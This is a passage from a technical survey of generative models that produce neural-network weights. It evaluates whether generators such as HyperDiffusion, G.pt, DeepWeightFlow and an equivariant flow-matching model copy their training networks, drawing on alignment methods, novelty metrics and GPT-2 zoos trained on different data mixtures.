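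They then tried the remedies usually used against copying in image generators. The table shows some of the results. Distances are from generated networks to the nearest training network. HyperDiffusion's shape error is its average distance from the test shapes (lower is better).

| Version | Hyper-Representations: accuracy, distance | G.pt: accuracy, distance | HyperDiffusion: shape error, distance |
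|---|---|---|---|
| Training networks | 65.2%, 50.0 | 94.4%, 3.64 | 0.026, 109.5 |
| Original generator | 57.5%, 8.1 | 94.0%, 2.25 | 0.036, 7.0 |
| One third of the training | 33.8%, 7.9 | 94.0%, 2.40 | 0.035, 7.4 |
| Narrower generator | 44.1%, 7.9 | 93.6%, 2.51 | 0.039, 22.5 |
| Fewer layers | 42.2%, 7.9 | 86.6%, 3.70 | 0.033, 3.2 |
| 20% dropout | 44.7%, 7.3 | 92.5%, 3.13 | 0.034, 6.1 |
| Noise added to training weights | 57.8%, 8.1 | 92.9%, 2.37 | 0.033, 3.2 |

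No change made the samples much more novel without making them worse. The G.pt version with fewer layers produced networks as far from the zoo as a real training network is, but they were nearly eight points less accurate. The narrower HyperDiffusion tripled its distance to 22.5 with a small loss in quality, but that distance is still far below 109.5.

This does not rule out the size of the generators as a cause, because even the smaller versions were large relative to their training data. The smallest HyperDiffusion still had about 800 million parameters for 101 million numbers in its training set, and the smallest Hyper-Representations had 118 million for 7.1 million. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) covers a wider range of sizes on a simple two-dimensional dataset and describes how a growing model goes from missing the distribution,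 through partial generalization, to copying. Weight generators might also have a useful middle range, but halving an oversized model would not be enough to find it.

Adding training data raised the score for G.pt but not for Hyper-Representations. Zeng and colleagues increased G.pt's zoo from 2.1 million to 20.4 million checkpoints, and its score rose from −8.5 to 3.5. They increased the Hyper-Representations zoo from 2,896 to 24,136 checkpoints, and the score stayed at −13.6. The average distance from a sample to the zoo rose only from 8.1 to 9.2, while training networks were still about 48 apart. The score was probably at its floor both times and could not have reflected so small a change.

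The size of each generator relative to its training data may explain the difference. At 200 checkpoints per run, G.pt's larger zoo covers about 100,000 runs, whose final checkpoints contain around 800 million numbers. If G.pt kept its 378 million parameters, it would no longer have enough to store each number separately. The larger zoo for Hyper-Representations contains only about 59 million numbers, roughly a quarter of the generator's parameter count. Zeng and colleagues accept that much more data might eventually help Hyper-Representations, but they suspect a deeper problem in how these generators treat weights.

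Neuron order is one such problem. The networks used to train HyperDiffusion all start from the same weights, so their neurons are in roughly matching order. Zeng and colleagues tried enlarging the zoo with copies whose neurons were randomly reordered. With one extra ordering per network and twice as much training, the generator no longer produced recognizable shapes, and with three or more its training failed to converge. Reordering adds valid training examples, but it also scatters a cluster of similar weight vectors across distant parts of weight space, and HyperDiffusion has no built-in way to treat the reordered copies as equivalent.

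Hyper-Representations also trains on reordered networks through its contrastive loss, and Zeng and colleagues tested whether it had learned that reordering neurons leaves a network's output unchanged. When they passed a network and a reordered version of it through the autoencoder, the two decoded networks differed in accuracy by 6.0 points on average, and their error overlap was 0.62 instead of 1. They also tested sign flips. Because these classifiers use tanh, and tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), multiplying a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights by −1 also leaves the output unchanged. After this change, the error overlap fell to 0.19.

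For comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary diffusion model on photographs of flowers. When trained on 100 or 500 photographs, the model often produced a training image or its mirror image. When trained on 2,749, the number of networks HyperDiffusion was trained on, it produced images that were no more similar to the training images than the training images were to one another. The number of training examples alone therefore doesn't explain HyperDiffusion's copying. Zeng and colleagues point out that the two cases also differ in the model's size and design, the variety of the data and the training recipe, so the result doesn't show that weights are inherently harder to model.

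Another experiment on images suggests a test that would suit weight generators. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained two diffusion models on separate sets of 2,048 face photographs and measured how similar their outputs were as training went on. Two models with no training images in common can agree only on what the datasets share, so agreement is evidence against copying. The paper found that image models generalize before they memorize, and it recommends stopping training early. Early stopping did not keep the weight generators from copying. After a third of the usual training, G.pt and HyperDiffusion still made close copies, and Hyper-Representations made equally close copies that worked much worse.

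Zeng and colleagues changed their conclusion between versions. In 2025 they wrote that modeling changes and data augmentation could not effectively reduce the copying. In the CVPR abstract, they instead name limited data, oversized generators and too little use of the structure of weights as possible causes. The later explanation fits the evidence better, since more data changed G.pt's behavior.

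### Whether a score of 3.5 means that G.pt generalized

Zeng and colleagues interpret the rise from −8.5 to 3.5 as a sign that more data reduces copying in G.pt. The distances support this. Training networks are closer together in the larger zoo, with an average distance to the nearest neighbor of 2.70, compared with 3.64 in the smaller one. Yet the average distance from G.pt's samples to the nearest training network rose from 2.25 to 2.78, whereas continued copying would have kept the samples close to the zoo.

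However, a perfect sampler should score about 0, and it would score as far from 0 as 3.5 only about once in 2,000 tries. The samples are therefore slightly too far from the zoo, which is a sign of underfitting by the definition of Z_U. The effect may be small, because the score grows with the number of networks tested. With 1,000 generated and 1,000 held-out networks, a score of 3.5 would mean that the generated network was farther from the zoo in 54.5% of pairs instead of 50%. The average distances differ by only 3%.

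The main difficulty is that Z_U depends only on distance. Adding noise to a copy moves it away from the zoo, so a generator that copied networks inaccurately could get any score from the floor to well above zero. For example, at 3.70, samples from the G.pt version with fewer layers were about as far from the zoo as real networks, but that version had simply become worse at generating digit classifiers.

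An underfitted generator can still generalize. A generator that fits its zoo exactly only returns the networks in it, so anything new has to come from errors in the fit, which may lead to other good networks or to broken ones. To tell which happened with G.pt, researchers would need to know how accurate the new samples are and whether noisy copies at a distance of 2.78 are just as accurate. The rise in the score is good evidence that the original G.pt copied partly because its zoo was too small, but weaker evidence that the retrained one learned p(w).

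### Later standards for evaluation

Kai Wang, the first author of the p-diff paper, also co-wrote, with two others, a 2026 position paper that argues for treating weights as a major kind of data for generative AI. Wang and colleagues accept the findings on copying and call the concern "not hypothetical". They ask researchers to compare generators for a fixed architecture with retrieval of the nearest training network, interpolation between aligned networks and averages of several networks. Generators that adapt to a task should be compared with ordinary fine-tuning given the same time and memory, and generators for new architectures should be tested on architecture families they have not seen. Wang and colleagues also want researchers to report diversity, robustness and copying alongside accuracy.

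They still claim that generators can go beyond what training finds. They argue that a generator learns from many networks at once, while an optimizer follows a single path, and they cite G.pt as evidence that generators can reach distinct regions of weight space. The published version of G.pt made near copies, which weakens the example. They also write that noise and dropout reduce memorization. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, 20% dropout did increase the distance between G.pt's samples and the zoo from 2.25 to 3.13, but it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Dropout had no such effect on the other generators, and added noise did little for any of them.

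Piven and colleagues turned the concern into a single measure. For each network they record its accuracy, its maximum error overlap with the zoo and its maximum weight similarity to the zoo,

WCS(w) = max over i of (w · P_i w_i) / (‖w‖ ‖P_i w_i‖)

where P_i reorders the neurons of training network w_i to match w as closely as possible. After scaling the three scores to comparable ranges, they match generated networks one to one with networks from the zoo, choosing the pairing with the smallest average squared difference between their scores. The square root of that average is W_2, and their measure, Joint Wasserstein Similarity, is

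JWS = max(0, 1 − W_2/√3)

with W_2 averaged over several random subsets of the zoo. For example, a generated network with scaled scores (0.9, 0.5, 1.0) paired with a training network at (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) has W_2 = 0.5, which gives a JWS of 0.71. A value of 1 means that the generated networks have the same mixture of accuracy and similarity as independently trained ones.

Piven and colleagues applied the measure to a zoo of 10,000 digit classifiers.

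| Networks | Accuracy | Error overlap | Weight similarity | JWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently trained | 95.9% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Training networks with noise added | 92.2% | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| SANE samples | 93.9% | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Samples from a flow-matching transformer | 72.0% | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Samples from their equivariant generator | 94.4% | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

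Noisy copies can have less error overlap with the zoo than independently trained networks do, so by that measure alone a perturbed copy can seem more novel than a new training run. This is mostly because noisy copies make more errors, which limits how high their overlap can be. A network that gets 7.8% of images wrong cannot have an overlap above 0.53 with one that gets 4.1% wrong, even if it repeats all of the other network's mistakes. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, noisy copies and independent networks had almost the same overlap (0.610 and 0.609), although the noisy copies' weight similarity to the zoo was 0.995.

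Accuracy and error overlap together are also not enough to show whether a generator copies its training networks. SANE's samples and those of the equivariant generator have nearly the same accuracy and the same overlap, and only weight similarity shows that SANE's samples lie very close to training networks. The low error overlap reported in the p-diff and RPG papers was therefore not strong evidence of novelty. This limitation doesn't undermine Zeng and colleagues' negative results, because they also measured distances in weight space.

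JWS also has weaknesses. It gives 0.54 to both the noisy copies, which work but are not new, and the transformer's samples, which are new but work badly. Even randomly initialized networks score 0.15 for digits and 0.31 for CIFAR-10. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the total.

Piven and colleagues also tested how copying depends on zoo size, using zoos of 100 to 50,000 small classifiers for a different set of digit images. When the zoo was small, generators without built-in symmetry were highly accurate, but their error overlap and weight similarity were close to 1, so they were returning training networks. Judged by accuracy alone, these generators would seem to work best with very little data.

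For generators that respond to a task description, the most useful control is comparison with retrieved networks. In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw reports that networks generated from samples of unfamiliar datasets outperformed networks retrieved from the zoo, including their own nearest neighbors, as well as networks trained from scratch and those from an existing generator. The method therefore does more than look up a stored network. However, the largest gains came after a short period of further training, so they are better evidence of good starting points than of finished weights for a new task.

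## Generators that handle the reordering of neurons

HyperDiffusion stopped working once its model zoo contained several neuron orderings of each network, so a weight generator needs a way to handle neuron order. Researchers can build a zoo whose networks already share an order, reorder the neurons before training the generator, or design a generator for which the order makes no difference.

### Zoos that share an order

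Networks trained from the same starting network, such as p-diff's checkpoints, inherit its neuron order. Unrelated published checkpoints have no common starting network, so a model zoo built from them does not inherit a shared order.

Kim, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *NNiT*, used a graph hypernetwork to generate weights with a shared neuron order. The hypernetwork takes a description of an architecture as a graph, in which each node is an operation such as a layer, and outputs the weights of every layer. Its final stage is convolutional, so neighboring entries of a weight matrix are computed from shared features and tend to be similar. The resulting matrices had the same visible patterns across random seeds, unlike matrices from ordinary training.

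Kim and colleagues then cut the matrices into small square patches, as is done with images, and trained a diffusion transformer on them. A wider layer only needs more patches, so the transformer can generate layers of widths that were not in its training zoo. On simulated robot-control tasks, the generated networks succeeded more than 85% of the time at unseen widths, where SANE and D2NWG failed.

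However, this zoo contains a hypernetwork's outputs rather than the results of ordinary training. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method narrows the training distribution. So even from a perfect fit, we could learn little about the weights that gradient descent usually finds.

### Aligning networks before training

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) introduced the standard alignment method in *Git Re-Basin*. Given a reference network w_A and another network w_B, the method looks for the reordering π that minimizes ‖w_A − π(w_B)‖². Reordering does not change the length of w_B, so this is the same as maximizing the dot product w_A · π(w_B).

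Suppose the reference is the toy network (2, −1, 1, 1) and the other network is (−1.1, 2.1, 1, 0.9). Their dot product is −2.4. Swapping the second network's neurons gives (2.1, −1.1, 0.9, 1) and raises the dot product to 7.2, so the method makes the swap. The average of the reference and the swapped network is (2.05, −1.05, 0.95, 1), which works, whereas the average without the swap would not.

With one hidden layer, a fast algorithm finds the best order of neurons exactly. With more hidden layers, the best order for one layer depends on the order of the layers next to it, because each weight matrix connects two layers. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the exact problem is then NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Their approximate method finds the best order for one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes.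 The whole process usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

They also constructed pairs of networks that perform well but that no reordering of neurons can connect by a straight line of low loss. Alignment therefore works as well as it does partly because of the kind of solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds.

To align a zoo, researchers pick one network as the reference and match all the others to it, which requires every network to have the same architecture. Alignment removes only a small part of the variation. It reduced the average distance between two networks from 28.4 to 25.5 in a zoo of 100 digit classifiers, and from 30.4 to 29.0 in a zoo of 100 copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 trained from different random starts.

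### DeepWeightFlow

Those two zoos come from the experiments on *DeepWeightFlow*, which Gupta, Biggs and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. For each task, they trained 100 networks from different random starts and kept only the final weights. They aligned most architectures with Git Re-Basin, but for transformers they used TransFusion, a 2025 method. TransFusion first pairs up attention heads by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices, which do not change when the neurons are reordered. It then aligns the rows and columns within each head.

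The generator uses flow matching on the whole weight vector, with a plain feedforward network as its velocity field. For the largest networks, PCA first compresses each weight vector to 98 or 99 numbers. This loses almost no information, because the zoo has only 100 networks. For ResNets, Gupta and colleagues also pass some data through each generated network to reset its normalization layers, as SANE does. Generated ResNet-18s scored about 93% with this step and 10%, the same as guessing, without it.

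The generated networks have accuracies close to those of the training networks. The largest is a version of the language model BERT with 118 million weights that predicts the ratings of Yelp reviews. Its predictions have a rank correlation of 0.791 with the true ratings, compared with 0.790 for the trained networks.

The table shows the effect of alignment at different widths of the velocity network. Accuracies are in percent.

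| Generated network | Weights | Trained | Velocity network width | With alignment | Without alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 26,506 | 96.3 | 512 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| | | | 128 | 91.7 | 89.7 |
| | | | 64 | 57.8 | 25.5 |
| Small vision transformer | 2.8 million | 83.3 | 384 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| | | | 128 | 69.1 | 41.2 |
| | | | 64 | 43.1 | 12.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 94.5 | 1,024 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
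| | | | 128 | 58.0 | 47.6 |
| | | | 64 | 29.9 | 21.9 |

Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that alignment helps when the generator is small. They support this more clearly than the paper's own conclusion, which is that alignment helps to generate very large networks but has no benefit for moderate ones. A narrow velocity network benefits from alignment even on the digit classifiers, while a wide one gains at most 0.1 points on ResNet-18. For BERT, alignment raised the correlation by at most 0.003, which is less than the spread between generated networks.

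A wide generator may not need its training networks to be aligned, partly because it can memorize them. The widest generator of digit classifiers has about 27 million parameters, while its 100 training networks contain only 2.65 million numbers in total. If the generator memorizes, it can store a network whose neurons are in an unusual order like any other vector.

The distances reported for *DeepWeightFlow* fit this explanation. After alignment, the generated digit classifiers are on average 1.75 from the nearest training network, while the training networks are 23.0 from their nearest neighbors. For ResNet-18, the distances are 0.36 and 28.0. The ratios, 0.08 and 0.01, are similar to or lower than the ratio that marked HyperDiffusion's samples as copies.

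The reverse distance, from each digit classifier in the zoo to the nearest of 100 generated ones, averages 9.7 with a standard deviation of 10.4. Copying would give values very close to these, which Gupta and colleagues measured. If each sample were a slightly noisy copy of a randomly chosen training network, 100 samples would cover about 63 of the 100 networks. The covered networks would have a copy about 1.75 away, and the others would be about 23.0 from the nearest sample. The average would be 0.634 × 1.75 + 0.366 × 23.0 = 9.5, with a standard deviation of 10.2.

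Gupta and colleagues argue that the generated networks are diverse, mainly on the basis of error overlap. A generated ResNet-18 has a maximum overlap of 0.63 with the zoo, and a generated digit classifier has 0.82. But on a plot of overlap against accuracy, the generated digit classifiers fall in the same place as training networks with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added. That noise moves 26,506 weights a distance of about 0.01 × √26,506 = 1.6, which is close to 1.75. Gupta and colleagues then compared the generated networks directly with the noisy ones, found that they differed, and took this as evidence that the generated networks are not noisy copies, but two noisy copies of the same network also differ from each other.

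The nearest-neighbor distances are the strongest evidence against diversity, although Gupta and Biggs cite them as further support for it in their April 2026 summary of *DeepWeightFlow*.

### A generator built around the symmetry

Piven and colleagues trained their generator on many more networks, all independently trained and none aligned. Their velocity field represents a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node, each weight is an edge, and bias terms have their own nodes. Each node i has features h_i, each edge has features e_ij initialized from the current noisy weight, and the whole graph has a summary u.

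The velocity field then updates the features in rounds of message passing:

m_i = Σ_j M(h_i, h_j, e_ij, u)

h_i ← h_i + N(h_i, m_i, u)

e_ij ← e_ij + E(h_i, h_j, e_ij, u)

M, N and E are small neural networks. In every round, each neuron collects messages from the neurons it connects to and updates its features, and then each weight updates its features from those of the two neurons at its ends. The summary u also changes in every round. After the last round, another small network computes each weight's velocity from the features of its edge.

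Every neuron uses the same M, N and E, hidden neurons in the same layer start with the same label, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. So if two hidden neurons in the same layer swap places, their features and the velocities of their weights swap too, and nothing else changes. Input and output neurons have distinct labels because each stands for a particular pixel or digit and is not interchangeable with the others.

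This design makes alignment unnecessary. Reordering the neurons of networks in the zoo leaves the expected loss unchanged, because every ordering of the noise is equally likely. When Piven and colleagues trained the generator on an aligned version of their digit zoo, its samples reached 94.3% accuracy, compared with 94.4% without alignment.

### Results on larger zoos

Piven and colleagues used 10,000 digit classifiers with the 26,506-weight architecture that DeepWeightFlow had generated, and 50,000 small convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10. On this larger digit zoo, DeepWeightFlow's samples scored 10.9% without alignment, about the same as guessing. All 36 versions they tried without alignment scored between 9% and 11%, while the best version with alignment reached 72.9%. Alignment therefore matters greatly for DeepWeightFlow on a moderate-sized network if the zoo is too large to store.

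Joint Wasserstein Similarity (JWS), the measure that combines accuracy, error overlap and aligned weight similarity, gives the following results for CIFAR-10.

| Networks | Accuracy | Error overlap | Weight similarity | JWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently trained | 79.6% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| P-diff | 10.0% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| DeepWeightFlow | 10.0% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| DeepWeightFlow, aligned zoo | 39.6% | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
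| Flow-matching transformer | 43.7% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| SANE, aligned zoo | 72.9% | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Equivariant generator | 75.3% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Only the equivariant generator produces samples that both work and are about as far from the zoo as a newly trained network would be. P-diff's score is weak evidence of how well it performs in its usual setting, because its designers built it for checkpoints from a single run.

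Piven and colleagues estimated what a perfect generator would score by training 100 more networks for each dataset with new random seeds and scoring them like generated ones. These networks scored 0.990 for digits and 0.995 for CIFAR-10. The equivariant generator scored clearly lower, at 0.91 and 0.92, so it hasn't fully matched p(w) even on these three statistics. Its digit classifiers are 1.5 points less accurate than trained ones, and their accuracy varies twice as much.

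Piven and colleagues also refine the samples. They mix each finished digit classifier with fresh noise, three parts network to one part noise, run the flow again from that point, and repeat this ten times. Without this step, JWS for digits was 0.78 and the weight similarity was 0.43, lower than the 0.56 of independent networks. Refinement raised the similarity to 0.55. The amount of noise is adjustable and differs between the two datasets, so some of the close match could come from tuning it.

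### Copying, collapse and zoo size

Piven and colleagues tested zoo size using classifiers with only 1,266 weights. They compared their generator, which has 2 million parameters, with versions of DeepWeightFlow and the flow-matching transformer that each have more than 10 million. Each table cell gives the accuracy of the generated networks and their weight similarity to the closest of all 50,000 trained networks. For independently trained networks, accuracy is about 89% and similarity is about 0.63.

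| Networks in the zoo | Equivariant | DeepWeightFlow | DeepWeightFlow, aligned | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 0.79 | 89%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.00 | 86%, 0.99 |
| 800 | 80%, 0.65 | 85%, 0.98 | 86%, 0.97 | 75%, 0.93 |
| 3,000 | 86%, 0.63 | 12%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.92 | 14%, 0.60 |
| 12,000 | 87%, 0.62 | 16%, 0.52 | 49%, 0.60 | 72%, 0.63 |
| 50,000 | 87%, 0.63 | 14%, 0.52 | 60%, 0.64 | 82%, 0.62 |

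Without alignment, DeepWeightFlow copies the networks in small zoos and collapses as the zoos grow. A version with 2 million parameters worked with 400 networks but failed with 800, while a version with 10.6 million partly worked with 1,500 and failed with 3,000. Both failed once they had fewer than about three parameters for each weight in the zoo. Alignment delayed the collapse, but the generator still produced near copies at 3,000 networks, so at that size alignment mostly made copying easier.

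The transformer has no built-in symmetry, and it too copies small zoos and collapses on medium ones. With 12,000 or more training networks, however, it starts to produce new networks that work, and at 50,000 its JWS is 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the equivariant generator. These classifiers have two hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, which allow about 8 × 10¹⁷ orderings, so the transformer can have seen only a tiny fraction of them. Built-in symmetry is therefore not strictly necessary, at least for networks this small, but it greatly reduces the number of examples needed.

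Equivariance does not prevent copying. When trained on only 100 networks, the equivariant generator produces samples that are much closer to those networks than independently trained networks would be. These samples also perform worse than the copies that other generators make.

### What the match says about novelty

The evidence against copying is good for the larger zoos. The digit generator has 8 million parameters for a zoo of 265 million numbers, whereas the generators that Zeng and colleagues found to be copying had at least five parameters per number. A copy with its neurons reordered would still make the same mistakes as the original, so its error overlap would be near 1, but the samples' overlap is 0.47. Adding noise to the copy could lower the overlap, but its weights would still be very similar to the original's after alignment. Git Re-Basin is approximate and could miss the right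 order, but a copy should be an easy case because each neuron in the first layer has 785 incoming numbers that would match.

The generated digit classifiers are also not simple blends of two networks. If two weight vectors have equal length and their cosine similarity is not negative, their average has a cosine similarity of at least about 0.71 with each of them. The generated classifiers have only 0.55 with their closest match. An average of many aligned networks could have a similarity that low, though, and the main comparison includes noisy copies but no averages, which are one of the baselines that Wang and colleagues ask for.

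Even a JWS of 1 would not prove that a generator had learned p(w), because JWS compares three numbers per network, and two very different distributions over 26,506 weights could agree on all three. The generator might, for example, produce only certain kinds of solutions to the task. Piven and colleagues partly checked for this by comparing 100 generated digit classifiers with one another. On average, each classifier's similarity to its closest match was 0.53, so the generator does not keep returning the same few networks.

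### Other tasks, unseen widths and the limits of the result

One equivariant generator can handle many architectures because it uses the same small networks to process every neuron and weight. Piven and colleagues trained one on 100,000 classifiers, with 5,000 for each of 20 tabular datasets and a total of 16 architectures. Its samples averaged 82.2% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the networks it was trained on. DeepWeightFlow had done poorly on a smaller version of this problem. When one model covered four datasets and several architectures, the accuracy of its digit classifiers fell from 96.8% to 54.1%.

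They then generated networks whose hidden layers were half as wide or one and a half times as wide as any the generator had seen for that task. The narrow ones averaged 79.0%, compared with 79.5% for narrow networks trained from scratch. The wide ones averaged 82.4%, compared with 84.0% for their trained counterparts. Some individual datasets showed much larger differences, in both directions. On a letter-recognition dataset, generated narrow networks scored 54.4% and trained ones 79.5%. On a small dataset called hayes-roth, the generated networks scored 79.4% and the trained ones 65.4%.

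Piven and colleagues present the second result as a sign that width transfer can produce better small networks. It also means that the generator did not learn the distribution of narrow trained networks, because its networks would then have scored about 65% too. They score much closer to the 81.5% of full-width networks, so the generator probably carries over what it learned at full width. Comparing them with trained full-width networks that had half their hidden neurons removed would have tested whether a generator is needed to get this result.

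In another experiment, the zoo held 5,000 classifiers trained to predict income in California and 5,000 trained for Puerto Rico. The generator received a number c that was 0 for California and 1 for Puerto Rico. When c was around 0.5, which never occurred in training, single generated networks did about as well across both places as the combined predictions of one network from each. No network in the zoo had learned from both places, so the generator was usefully blending networks from the two. Averaging the weights of one network from each place also worked better after alignment, so part of this ability does not need a generator.

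All these results concern small networks. The tabular classifiers have one or two hidden layers and at most a few thousand weights, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers have 19,450. The digit classifiers are the largest, with 26,506 weights, about 4,500 times fewer than the BERT model that DeepWeightFlow generated. Piven and colleagues did not test transformers or tasks missing from the zoo, and they note that dense graphs take a lot of memory and computing time. The CIFAR-10 generator has 77 million parameters and trained for 60 hours on eight graphics processors. It produces a classifier in 25 seconds, while ordinary training takes 86. Counting the time spent training the generator and the 50,000 networks it learned from, it would start to save time only after about 100,000 samples.

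## Language models that differ only in their training data

In most of the zoos described so far, the networks learned the same task from the same data and differ because of random choices during training. Biggs and colleagues instead varied the training data. Their zoo can show how much the data determines a language model's weights, and whether a generator can produce weights for a data mixture it has never seen.

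### A zoo with one planned difference

For each of three GPT-2 sizes (51, 124 and 355 million weights), the zoo holds 100 copies of one partly trained model, the trunk. Each copy spent the last 15% of its training on a mixture of web pages, Python code, mathematical web pages, books and French. A mixture is a list of five proportions that sum to one. Five of the mixtures are pure, meaning that all the text comes from one domain, and four copies trained on each. The other 80 copies each trained on a different random mixture, which makes 85 mixtures in all.

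The copies have the same architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and amount of training text, which is 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. They differ only in their data mixture and random seed. All three model sizes use the same 85 mixtures, so agreement between the sizes is weaker confirmation than agreement between three separate experiments would be.

The length of the shared trunk affects how clearly the data shows up in the weights. In a trial with 12 small models, Biggs and colleagues found that the distance between models with different mixtures was 4.1 times the distance between models with the same mixture when the copies trained separately for the last 15% of training, and 2.9 times when they did so for the last 60%. With more separate training, the random differences grew faster than the differences due to the data.

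### What the weights show without a generator

Every copy starts with the trunk's weights, so Biggs and colleagues studied each copy's displacement from the trunk, d_i = w_i − w_trunk. The table summarizes their findings.

| Measure | 51M | 124M | 355M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of displacements, same pure domain | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Cosine similarity, different pure domains | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
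| Cosine similarity, different pure domains, after subtracting the average displacement | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Share of variance due to the mixture (pure domains) | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| The same share, corrected for chance | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| Share of variance that a quadratic formula predicts for left-out blends | 33% | 34% | 22% |
| Effective number of dimensions | 4.5 | 5.6 | 8.7 |

Two copies trained on the same pure domain moved in nearly the same direction. Copies trained on different domains also moved in partly similar directions, because all 100 copies drifted partly the same way as training continued. With this shared drift removed, the directions for different domains were almost unrelated.

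The share of variance compares the spread between groups of copies with the spread within them. Suppose each model has a single weight, two copies trained on code end at 1 and 3, and two trained on French end at 9 and 11. The group means are 2 and 10, and the overall mean is 6. The squared distances from the group means to the overall mean, counted once per copy, add up to 4 × 16 = 64. The squared distances from each copy to its group mean add up to 4, so the mixture accounts for 64/68, or 94%, of the variation. Random differences between copies also push group means apart, so this figure is a little too high. The standard correction lowers it to 89% in this example and to 82% for the largest real models.

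Even the corrected figures are an upper limit on how much the mixture matters, because they come from the five pure domains, which are the most extreme mixtures possible. The denominator is also unusually small, because two copies with the same mixture share their initial weights and the first 85% of their training, and differ only through randomness in the final stretch. Random initialization was the largest source of variation in the classifiers that Tosti Guerra and colleagues studied, and the shared trunk removes it. In a zoo of independently trained language models, the data would probably account for a much smaller share of the variation.

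For the blends, Biggs and colleagues used a prediction test. They removed one mixture, fitted a formula that predicts displacement from the five proportions to the remaining models, and compared its prediction d̂ for the missing mixture with the average displacement d̄ of the remaining models:

R² = 1 − Σ‖d − d̂‖² / Σ‖d − d̄‖²

A value of 0 means that the formula does no better than predicting the average. On blends, a linear formula scored between −0.09 and 0.05. A quadratic formula, which also uses products of two proportions, scored between 0.22 and 0.34, leaving most of the variation among blends unexplained. The quadratic formula did worse on the pure domains, scoring −0.25 for the largest models.

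The models' predictions follow the same pattern. Biggs and colleagues recorded each model's most likely next token at 327,680 positions in held-out text. Models trained on different pure domains disagreed at 37% to 41% of positions, and copies trained on the same pure domain disagreed at 17% to 19%. Two models trained on different blends disagreed at only 18% to 20%, about as often as the same-domain copies. The paper's summary that different mixtures roughly double the disagreement therefore applies to pure domains but not to blends, which make up most of the zoo.

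The effective number of dimensions measures how many directions the models vary along. If the variances along the PCA directions are λ_i, it equals (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², which is 4 for four equal variances. Five proportions that sum to one have four free values, so the value of 4.5 for the smallest models suggests that the zoo varies mainly along the dimensions its designers chose. Estimates for independently trained image classifiers ranged from about 40 to over 200, although they came from a different method. The distribution of weights in this zoo is much easier for a generator to learn.

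The trunk also keeps the models in one low-loss region. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) tests for this by training copies of a partly trained network on differently ordered data and looking for a barrier, which is a rise in error along the straight line between them. Biggs and colleagues tested 40 pairs at each size and found no barriers. By contrast, when Falk, Schürholt and Borth averaged independently trained image classifiers in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* (2025), accuracy fell as they added more networks, and alignment helped only slightly.

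### Generating a model for a new mixture

Weighted combinations of these models usually work, so a generator only has to choose the combination. Biggs and colleagues used the PCA method from *DeepWeightFlow* to reduce each model to a code of 50 numbers, then trained a flow-matching model on these codes with the mixture as an extra input.

The velocity network has about 51,000 parameters and trains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, which made it practical to train 85 generators, each without one of the mixtures. When that mixture was a pure domain, all four copies of it were left out.

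They scored the generated models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For each of the five domains, they took the absolute percentage difference between the perplexities of the generated model and the real model with the same mixture, and then averaged these differences. If the real model has a perplexity of 20 and the generated one has 19 or 21, the error is 5%.

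| Source of the model or prediction | 51M | 124M | 355M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real copy with the same mixture | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| The real model after compression to 50 numbers | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Generator | 4.1% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Retrieval of the real model with the nearest mixture | 5.8% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Quadratic formula | 6.5% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| Linear formula | 9.6% | 11.3% | 12.7% |
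| Trunk, with no further training | 12.7% | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| Weighted average of the pure-domain models | 14.9% | 15.5% | 22.3% |
| Generator trained on pure domains only | 25.1% | 35.2% | 35.8% |

Neither the generator nor retrieval had access to the held-out models, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The generator does better even though compression puts it at a disadvantage that retrieval doesn't have.

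The averages combine very different results for blends and pure domains. On the 80 blends, the generator's error was between 2.6% and 3.4%, compared with 4.3% to 4.4% for retrieval. On the five pure domains, its error was between 26% and 33%, about the same as retrieval's. Those five mixtures contribute more than a third of the generator's average error. A blend lies among other blends in the generator's training data, but a pure domain lies at the edge of the range, so the generator has to extrapolate. The last row of the table shows the reverse problem, where a generator trained only on pure domains could not interpolate between them.

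The advantage also shrinks as the models get larger. At 51 and 124 million weights, the generator beat retrieval on 61 of the 85 mixtures, but at 355 million it won on 43, about half. Its average was still better at that size because it won by more than it lost.

Biggs and colleagues argue that beating retrieval rules out copying, because a generator that copies the nearest training model can at best tie with retrieval. This is a reasonable argument against simple lookup, but it doesn't rule out blending. A decoded model is always a weighted combination of the zoo's members, and a blend of several neighbors should beat the single nearest one if perplexity changes smoothly with the mixture. An average of the two or three nearest real models, weighted by how close their mixtures are, would have been a more demanding baseline, and it is feasible here because there are no barriers between the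 models.

### Formulas and weighted averages

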